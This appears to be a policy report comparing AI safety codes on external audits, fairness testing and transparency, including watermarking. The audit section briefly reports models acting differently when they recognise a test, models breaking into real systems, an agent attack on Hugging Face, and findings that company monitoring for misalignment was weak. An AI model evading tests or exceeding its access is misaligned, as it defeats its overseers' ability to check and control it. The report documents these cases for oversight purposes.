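An auditor can test the model or examine the company's procedures. To test a gas company's chatbot, an auditor would send it messages reporting leaks and count how many it missed. An audit of procedures would establish who reads reports of missed messages, whether anyone checks the filter after each update, and whether someone answers the emergency line at night, which testing the chatbot would not show.

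Until recently, outsiders who assessed the most capable models mostly did so by testing them. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. The G7 code calls for independent external testing alongside a developer's own.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's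 autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened too early in development for a test of the final version to catch. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right to the extent that the danger comes from use inside the company. A test just before launch would catch many of the problems with the gas company's chatbot.

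METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of the broader kind of review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text of the models' reasoning.

### Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

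In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders would instead examine the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models and hold no equity in the company. Both companies had already pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord of September 2026.

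OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) taking part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms. These are useful to compare with the terms of METR's recent work at Anthropic, which METR described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarised.

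| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Time | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | About fifteen staff interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use | A handful of models, selected safety tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
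| Publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

In ordinary financial auditing, the client pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. METR and Transluce avoid this by taking no money from the companies they assess, but a company can still withdraw their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argued that accountants with such ties would probably have to step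 aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that the ties haven't kept it quiet, but the objection about authority is harder to answer.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The work may well be useful, but it is hard to count it as a third-party audit under a code like Canada's.

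OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the access OpenAI gave fell short of that. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, which were voluntary, but said they did not meet Altman's pledge.

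Apollo Research will place six of its staff at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under an unusual rule, they can't publish anything important an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These are decent protections, though readers who learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something still don't know what it was.

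### What METR found at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR rejected Anthropic's evidence and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, but it had surveyed too few people and counted one missing answer as a negative one. A company can make such mistakes in good faith, and outsiders would not notice them unless an evaluator asked for the data.

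The October review covered a more general danger, that models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predated the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

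The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have been too reassured, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the rest. The finding of low risk will also soon be out of date, since models keep getting more capable.

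METR had greater access for its next assessment and knew much more than it had in October, but its readers had to take more on trust. It reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a lot of uncertainty. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

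The outside work was useful even before METR began reading. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, containing the fourth of the four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Cotra doubts that "auditing" is the right word for this work yet. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can argue about it and standards can develop, which heavy redaction prevents. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that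 outside evaluation can become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies also have a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

Canada's measure contains no such duty. A developer that commissioned an audit, received a damning report and released its system unchanged would still have complied with the measure on audits. It could defend the release only by citing its own view of what was proportionate. Most signatories also can't expect METR to work with them for eleven weeks free of charge. A small firm that builds chatbots for gas companies will have to pay for an auditor, so it should agree beforehand what the auditor may see, who will receive the full report, and which findings would stop the launch.

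## Fairness: training data, bias tests and the choice of a measure

An auditor who checks a gas company's chatbot for missed leaks knows what a failure looks like, but one who checks a system for fairness first has to decide what counts as a failure, because people use the word "fairness" for at least four different things. An employer that uses generative AI for recruitment could be unfair in any of these senses.

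Equal quality of service means a system works about as well for one group as for another. If the employer's chatbot gives the right closing date for a job in English but often gets it wrong in Punjabi, Punjabi speakers get worse service, even if the chatbot is polite.

Equal treatment of matched cases means that changing only a person's group doesn't change the result. A tool treats matched cases unequally if, for example, it recommends a CV with the name Emily but rejects the same CV with the name Fatima.

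Avoiding stereotypes means not tying groups to particular roles or traits. An image generator is stereotyping if it draws a man whenever an employer asks for a picture of an engineer for its careers page, even though it has not denied anyone a job.

Fair outcomes depend on how people use a system's output. Suppose a hiring tool is not given applicants' names but marks down gaps in employment, and the employer interviews whoever scores highest. Women who took time off to raise children would be less likely to get an interview, and a test that swapped the names on CVs would not detect this.

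A developer can look for bad Punjabi, name effects and stereotyped pictures before release. It can't see whom the employer interviews.

### How the codes treat bias

Canada's code has two fairness measures. Both apply to developers, whether or not the public can use the system, but not to managers. Developers commit to assessing and curating their training data "to manage data quality and potential biases". They also commit to using a variety of methods to test for biased output and reduce the risk of it before release.

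Curating data means choosing, cleaning and balancing it. A developer might add Punjabi text or remove pages of racist abuse. But a crude filter for slurs will also delete pages on which people describe being abused. Accurate data can also lead to bias. If a company hired mostly men for twenty years, a faithful record of its decisions will teach a model that successful applicants tend to be men. Developers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from its data alone, so they also have to test its output.

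Under the August 2023 draft, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), developers, deployers and operators would all have assessed and mitigated the risk of biased output. The final code gives that task only to developers, although its stated outcome for fairness still covers "development and deployment". Yet the employer in the career-gap example is best placed to notice the problem. A manager still promises to assess foreseeable harm and to monitor the system for harmful effects, but neither promise mentions bias or requires testing for it.

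ISED's guide for managers has no fairness section either, because it follows the code's measures, but it covers fairness under other headings. Deployers can ask vendors for bias test results, monitor performance across demographic groups, include bias in their risk assessment, and consider how the system might harm children, the elderly or historically marginalised groups.

An employer that follows this advice will face practical problems. The vendor's results may come from general questions in English, which reveal little about how the tool sorts applications for warehouse jobs, so the employer should also try the tool on its own old CVs with the names swapped. Monitoring would catch the career-gap problem only if the employer knows which groups its applicants belong to, perhaps from a voluntary form that recruiters never see. If only twelve people from a group apply in a year, a single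 recommendation changes that group's recommendation rate by about eight percentage points.

The G7 code asks developers to test systems for harmful bias and discrimination, discuss both in public reports, and support research on avoiding them. It also encourages them to manage the quality of training data to reduce bias. The public reports are an advantage over Canada's two fairness measures, neither of which calls for publication. But neither the G7 code nor the OECD's original questionnaire specified a test for bias. The questionnaire asked how organisations reduce harmful bias and whether their public documents assess it, so a company could answer truthfully without giving any figures.

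The European code is the most specific of the three on most subjects, but not on fairness. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft left bias and discrimination out of its main list of risks, although the AI Act gives them as examples. The draft put the risk to non-discrimination on its list of optional risks, a list that Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called "shockingly broad".

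The final safety chapter, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes only a little further. It includes non-discrimination in a list of examples that providers draw on to identify possible systemic risks, and it names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of such risks. But the four risks that every provider has to consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Any other risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Bias in hiring would probably not qualify, since much older models can show it too. The drafters had some excuse, because the AI Act regulates recruitment tools separately as high-risk systems.

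The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers bias in training data. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a field, with a recommended length of 200 words, for any methods the provider used to address identifiable biases in the data. The AI Office and national authorities can request this field, but the form does not mark it for companies that build products on the model. A firm building a CV sorter, for example, would have to know to ask about these methods. Under the chapter, such companies can ask for further information they need to understand the model's limitations, and the provider should normally reply within 14 days.

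### One set of CVs, several verdicts

None of the three codes specifies how to measure bias, and an invented example shows why that matters. A tool reads the same 1,000 CVs twice, with only the names changed. It recommends 620 of them for interview when the names are common in group A and 550 when they are common in group B.

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in American employment practice, a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Here the rates are 55% and 62%, a ratio of 0.89, so the tool passes.

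A statistician might instead ask whether chance could explain the seven-point gap. For two separate samples of 1,000 people, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points. The gap is about 3.2 times as large (z ≈ 3.2), which makes it statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than once in 600 tests.

But these aren't separate samples, because each CV appears in both. A paired test, such as McNemar's, suits them better. It uses only the CVs whose result changed between the two sets of names. Suppose the tool recommended 100 CVs only under the A names and 30 only under the B names. If the names made no difference, the 130 changes should split about evenly. To get z, the tester divides the difference of 70 by the square root of 130.

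| Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.89 | Passes the four-fifths rule |
| Gap, treated as two separate samples | z ≈ 3.2 | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Gap, with each CV compared with itself | z ≈ 6.1 | Chance is a very unlikely explanation |

The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. With only 100 CVs, and 62 and 55 recommendations, the ratio would be the same but the separate-sample z would fall to about 1. The ratio can also obscure a large difference in rejection rates. A tool that recommended 950 CVs under the A names and 850 under the B names would still have a ratio of 0.89, but it would reject three times as many CVs under the B names as under the A names. Under Canada's code, the developer could report that its tool passed and a critic could report a significant bias against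 group B, with no way to settle which verdict counts.

Leaving out refusals can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the tool's safety filter had blocked any assessment of 100 of the 450 unsuccessful CVs with B names. A tester who excluded those CVs would find that the tool recommended 550 of the remaining 900, or 61%, against 62% for group A. The gap would almost disappear, although those 100 applicants still wouldn't get an interview. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, warn that many fairness audits discard refusals in this way.

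The wording of a test can also determine its result. Vladimirova and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the phrasing and the random settings, counted how often the output contained stereotyped keywords, and set a limit of 5%. The model exceeded the limit for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a human-resources memo.

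One small model isn't enough to tell how often such reversals happen, but an auditor who had used only one kind of prompt would have been confident in a conclusion that was wrong for many purposes. The employer should give more weight to the memos, while a publisher of children's books should give more weight to the stories.

Vladimirova and colleagues recommend paired prompts with the random settings held fixed, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A simple check for the CV tool would be to run every CV twice under the same name. If 130 results changed anyway, the name might not be why any particular applicant lost out, but chance would still not explain why group B lost out more often.

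### Why some fairness criteria conflict

A bias test that swaps only the names on applications compares two equally qualified sets of applicants. Real groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications, and then some reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once.

In another invented case, 1,000 people from each group apply for a job. Half of group A's applicants are suitable but only a quarter of group B's, perhaps because fewer of them had access to the right training. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the suitable applicants, and 80% of the people it recommends are suitable.

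| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Applicants the tool recommends | 500 | 250 |
| Suitable applicants among those recommended | 400 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants it recommends by mistake | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 750 (7%) |

A recommendation is equally reliable for both groups, but an unsuitable applicant from group A is three times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The employer could remove that difference by recommending more unsuitable applicants from group B, but recommendations would then be less reliable for that group.

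Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that really has the property the tool predicts, such as being suitable for the job. PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. FPR is the share of people without the property whom the tool wrongly picks, and FNR is the share of people with it whom the tool misses. If two groups have different values of p but the same PPV, they can't also have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

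Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that satisfied the maker's criterion could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

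Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions. First, a score should mean the same thing in every group, so that a score of 70%, for example, means a 70% chance. Second, people who turn out to have the predicted trait should get the same average score in each group. Third, so should people who turn out not to have it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the trait at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. They can hold approximately only if the rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to scores given by a human panel, because the proof doesn't depend on who or what assigns them.

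These results apply only to predictions that turn out right or wrong, so they don't justify an image generator that draws only male engineers. They don't justify the name-swapping result either, because the share of suitable applicants in that test is the same in both groups.

### How often developers publish bias results

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. It scored each on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to make sense of the result.

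Of the 186 release reports, 125 (67%) contained no evaluation of bias. Reuel and colleagues scored performance differences between groups separately, and 121 reports did not cover them. Companies averaged 0.76 out of 3 on bias, below the score for a vague mention.

Across all seven subjects, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The comparison somewhat favours the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies on each subject, which naturally cover it, while a developer's release report has to cover every subject. The 67% figure is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on this comparison.

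Three developers in the sample have signed Canada's code. Cohere averaged 1.83 on bias over six models, IBM 1.0 over two, and Salesforce 0 over four. These averages don't separate models released before and after a company signed. Reuel and colleagues also scored only the reporting, so a company could test thoroughly without publishing anything, and a detailed report may describe a badly biased model or a poor test.

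They also found that reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta's reports on its early Llama models, for example, contained detailed evaluations of bias, but its most recent report mentioned bias only vaguely. The average quarterly bias score fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but then rose to 1.09 in the third, higher than in any quarter of 2024. Only eleven models came out in that quarter, so it's too early to call this a recovery.

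Interviews with ten people at model developers suggest some reasons for the gaps. One interviewee at a company said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another thought bias depended too much on context to have good tests. Toxic content got more attention, partly because companies fear for their reputations. The sample is small, but the accounts fit the scores, which were higher for sensitive content than for bias.

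Vladimirova and colleagues found that the reports on individual models were similarly uneven. The report on GPT-5 mentions a test on BBQ, a set of questions used to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. The Gemini 3 Pro model card concentrates on safety and review processes, and the report on DeepSeek's third model contains little or nothing explicit about bias. An employer choosing between the models couldn't use these documents to tell which was fairer.

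### Should a code choose the metric?

There are good reasons for a code to leave the metric open. A ratio of recommendation rates is meaningless for an image generator, as is a count of male engineers for a translation tool. Choosing between conflicting criteria is a moral decision, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A fixed test may also be flawed. Reuel and colleagues point out that a test with only two genders leaves out non-binary people, and that an average can hide harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. And developers can train their models to pass a known test, as they can with safety benchmarks.

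But if the code doesn't specify a measure, the developer can choose one after seeing the results. The maker of the CV tool would naturally publish the 0.89. If a rival published only its BBQ score, an employer couldn't compare the two tools.

The case for prescribing a test seems stronger for CV sorting, because the decision is the same every time, a name-swapping test is easy to run, and the usual conflict between criteria doesn't arise. For general-purpose models, a code could more sensibly prescribe what developers have to report. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard "Fairness Card" that records the prompts, the groups compared, the random settings, the metrics and the treatment of refusals. They accept that this would be less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stayed the same across different prompts and scoring methods. A card wouldn't stop a company from releasing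 a biased model, but it would make it much easier to spot when a company had chosen a test that suited it.

Canada could get most of this benefit by asking developers to name their metric and pass mark before testing, and to publish the raw counts afterwards. For the CV tool, developers would need to publish only four counts: 520 CVs recommended under both sets of names, 100 only under the A names, 30 only under the B names, and 350 under neither. Anyone who preferred a different metric could then calculate it.

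## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and how AI content is marked

Different people want AI companies to disclose different things. Raw counts from a bias test would help a statistician, but not a newspaper's picture editor who has ten minutes to decide whether a reader's photograph of a collapsed bridge is real. The transparency principle in Canada's code covers four kinds of disclosure, each with its own audience.

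| Subject | Audience | Measure in Canada's code | Adequate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can and can't do | Businesses choosing a model, researchers | Developers publish information on capabilities and limitations | The version tested, the results, and known failures with their frequency |
| What it learned from | Authors, artists, researchers | Developers publish a description of the types of training data | The main sources by name, and how the developer obtained them |
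| Whether it made a given picture or text | Editors, platforms, the general public | Developers provide a reliable, free way to detect the system's output | A mark that survives ordinary sharing, an open detector and its error rates |
| Whether one is dealing with an AI | The person in the conversation | Managers clearly identify systems that people could mistake for humans | A plain notice before the person relies on anything |

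The developers' measures apply only to systems that the public can use, which the Government of Canada considers open to a wider range of misuse. The managers' measure applies to all systems.

A company can do well on one of these forms of transparency and badly on the others. A developer might publish two hundred pages about a model's abilities and still give the picture editor no way to check whether the photograph was AI-generated. The man who negotiated with Quinn, the dealership's chatbot, needed only a sentence telling him that Quinn was an AI.

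ISED suggests that managers write standard notices for chat, email and phone. It also suggests they consider whether a chatbot needs to use personal pronouns or claim to have emotions. This is sensible, because a human name and a chatty manner can undo the effect of a notice the customer saw two screens earlier.

Since August 2026, European Union law has required the chatbot's provider, rather than the business that runs it, to make this disclosure. The provider doesn't have to give notice where AI use is obvious from context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. A provider can build the notice in once for every dealership, whereas Canada's approach relies on each dealership to remember it. But the dealership chooses the name Quinn, so there is a good case for giving both the task.

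### What a system card should contain

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. A gas company choosing a model for its chatbot would want the card to list specific failures, such as losing track of instructions in 3 of 200 long conversations. A warning that the model "may produce inaccurate information" is true of every model, so it wouldn't help the company choose. Canada's measure sets no minimum content, so either disclosure would satisfy it.

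*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. Twelve had published the results of capability tests, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. This is probably because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas disclosing a risk could help someone sue the company.

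Outsiders also can't verify or interpret many of the published scores. Only two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Many of them publish model cards, but Wan and colleagues found that these generally leave such information out.

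The European code for general-purpose models calls for more detail than Canada's, but makes less of it public. A journalist, for example, has no right to see a company's Model Documentation Form. Canada's measure is vague, but it requires the developer to publish some information.

### What developers disclose about training data

Under Canada's code, a developer has to describe only the "types" of training data. "Books, websites and licensed material" would be enough, and a novelist could not learn from that description whether the developer trained a model on her books.

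The Transparency Index is more demanding. A developer can obtain data by crawling the web, buying licences, using its customers' conversations, paying people to write, or generating text with another model. For each kind of source, the index calls for disclosure of the five largest sources by volume. It also covers the size of the data and the mix of languages.

The EU's AI Act separately obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, they list the large public datasets and the main websites they used. The novelist might therefore learn that a provider used a collection known to contain pirated novels, but not whether it included hers. The statute Geist proposed for Canada would cover individual works.

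Most developers disclose very little about their data. The 13 companies in the index earned an average of 15% of the available points for describing its properties, and eight earned none. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason companies disclose so little. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion, and a company that publishes a detailed list of its sources may give evidence to future plaintiffs.

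Developers who let anyone download their models are not necessarily more open about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that showed full disclosure is possible by releasing its data and training code along with its model.

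### The Transparency Index and its fall

Canada's code lacks a list of yes-or-no indicators that outsiders can check, and the index comes close to being one. It has 100 indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about the effects. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, and the companies could then dispute the results.

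The average score in the index's latest edition, from December 2025, was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On average, companies earned 27% of the points for resources, 46% for the model and 49% for its use. IBM's score is strong evidence that a business can disclose this much, although IBM mostly sells to other companies, and suppliers that do so tended to score higher.

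The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the large apparent decline since then may partly reflect changes the researchers made to the test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Meta's fall from 60 to 31 as an example. Only nine of the indicators were the same as in 2024, 55 were completely new, and some of the others became stricter. For instance, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

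Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Answering the researchers raises a company's score. In 2025, the average rose by almost ten points after companies commented on their initial results. Cohere, which has signed Canada's code, declined to take part, as did Microsoft and Nvidia.

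The 17-point fall therefore exaggerates the decline in transparency, but some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025, so a company's latest system card may disclose more or less.

### How watermarks and provenance records work

Neither a system card nor a list of datasets would help the picture editor, who needs information that travels with the photograph.

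A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. A computer stores each pixel of an image as numbers, typically from 0 to 255. If a generator changes many of these numbers by one, in a pattern its developer knows, nobody will see the difference but a detector can find it. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes this method and some sturdier ones. Saving the image in a compressed format can erase tiny changes to single pixels, so a developer can instead spread the pattern across the image's broader structure, or put it in the random noise from which many image models start.

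One common method of watermarking text secretly divides the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model more likely to choose from one half. Unmarked text would use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If marked text does so 65% of the time, a 200-word passage will contain about 130 favoured words instead of 100. The standard deviation is about 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 20-word message would contain about 13 instead of 10, which often happens by chance. Short texts are therefore very hard to watermark, and a thorough paraphrase can remove the mark from long ones.

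A provenance record, such as the kind defined in the C2PA specification, is a note about an image's origin attached to the image file. The tool that made the image computes a short code from it and signs the code with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone changes the image or the record, the two no longer match.

The signature makes a record hard to forge but doesn't stop someone from removing it. Social media platforms often strip such data from uploaded files to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and a screenshot creates a new file without the record. A watermark may well survive a screenshot, but heavy cropping or compression can destroy it, and so can redrawing the picture with a second AI model. If the model is downloadable, the user may be able to delete the code that adds the watermark.

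The two methods work better together. If the record disappears, a surviving watermark can lead the editor to a stored copy. A fingerprint, which is a code computed from the image's content, can do the same when matched against a database, and it doesn't require altering the image.

A picture with no mark might still be AI-made, since the mark may have been lost or the generator may never have added one. A genuine, correctly signed photograph of a collapsed bridge could also be presented as showing a different bridge.

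### "Reliable and freely available"

Canada's code asks for a detection method that is "reliable and freely available" but sets no error rate. Whether a picture editor can trust a detector's flag also depends on how many of the incoming pictures are AI-made. This is true even of a detector that most people would call reliable, such as one that catches 95% of AI-made images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

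| In 10,000 pictures | One in ten is AI-made | One in a hundred is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI images flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Real images flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Flags that are right | 950 of 1,040 (91%) | 95 of 194 (49%) |

The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here s is the share of AI images that the detector catches, f is the share of real images it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all images that are AI-made. When AI images are rare, reducing f helps much more than raising s. Suppose 1% of images are AI-made. If a detector catches every AI image but also flags 1% of real ones, only about half of the images it flags are AI-made. If it catches 95% of AI images but flags only 0.1% of real ones, that share rises to about 91%.

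A developer that publishes only the 95% therefore leaves out the more important number. It should also measure both rates on pictures that people have compressed, cropped and reposted, because editors receive pictures in that condition.

A detector that looks for a watermark can have a very low false positive rate, since a real photograph is unlikely to contain the pattern by chance. But Canada's measure only requires each developer to detect the output of its own system. An editor checking a picture might have to run it through a separate detector for every major generator, and still couldn't tell whether it came from a generator whose maker offers no detector.

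"Freely available" can also conflict with "reliable", because a forger with unlimited use of a detector can keep altering a picture and testing it until the watermark no longer registers. Keeping the detector secret avoids this problem, but then the editor can't use it to check a picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues give the example of Meta, which said it watermarked its images invisibly but had not shared the model needed to detect the mark.

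### How many image generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, provenance records and known watermarks, and read the providers' documentation.

They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark (one used both). Only four systems (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake. Another five had labels that users could choose to leave off or pay to avoid, for a total of nine (18%).

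Of the companies that ran their own models, eight out of ten marked images. Among the 40 systems that relied on other companies' models, hosted models on the platform Hugging Face or did not name their model, only 11 marked any. Some model developers had a watermark available, but it was often missing from apps that other companies built on their models. Any code that leaves marking to whoever sells the finished product has this weakness. A few developers supply the models for a very large number of apps, so a watermark built into the model would reach more users than separate promises from app makers.

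The true rate of marking may have been somewhat higher than 38%, because the researchers could not detect secret watermarks and sometimes had to save images in ways that may have removed metadata. They tested images straight from the generator, and the share of AI images that still carry a mark on social media is probably lower, because platforms often strip metadata. The study predates the European duties, so it is a baseline for judging them rather than a test of compliance.

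None of the named providers had signed Canada's code, including the two Canadian ones, Ideogram and WOMBO. Ideogram marked its images with metadata. The researchers found no machine-readable mark on WOMBO's images, and only those from its free version carried a visible label.

### The European marking code

The EU now has both a voluntary code and a law on disclosing AI-generated content. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June. It is separate from the 2025 code for general-purpose models and has one section for providers of generative systems and another for deployers.

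Providers that sign will generally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the drafters judged that no single technique was good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may limit access to the detector to verified experts. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories will also keep existing marks on content that users input, where feasible, and will forbid users to remove the metadata deliberately.

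The European code is unusually clear about which parts are optional. Signatories must carry out measures introduced by "will" but can skip those introduced by "encouraged" or "may". Canada's code has no such convention. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the European code lets a company that prefers a different marking technique rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

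Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a company signs a voluntary code. It requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format and ensure that others can detect that it is AI-generated. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

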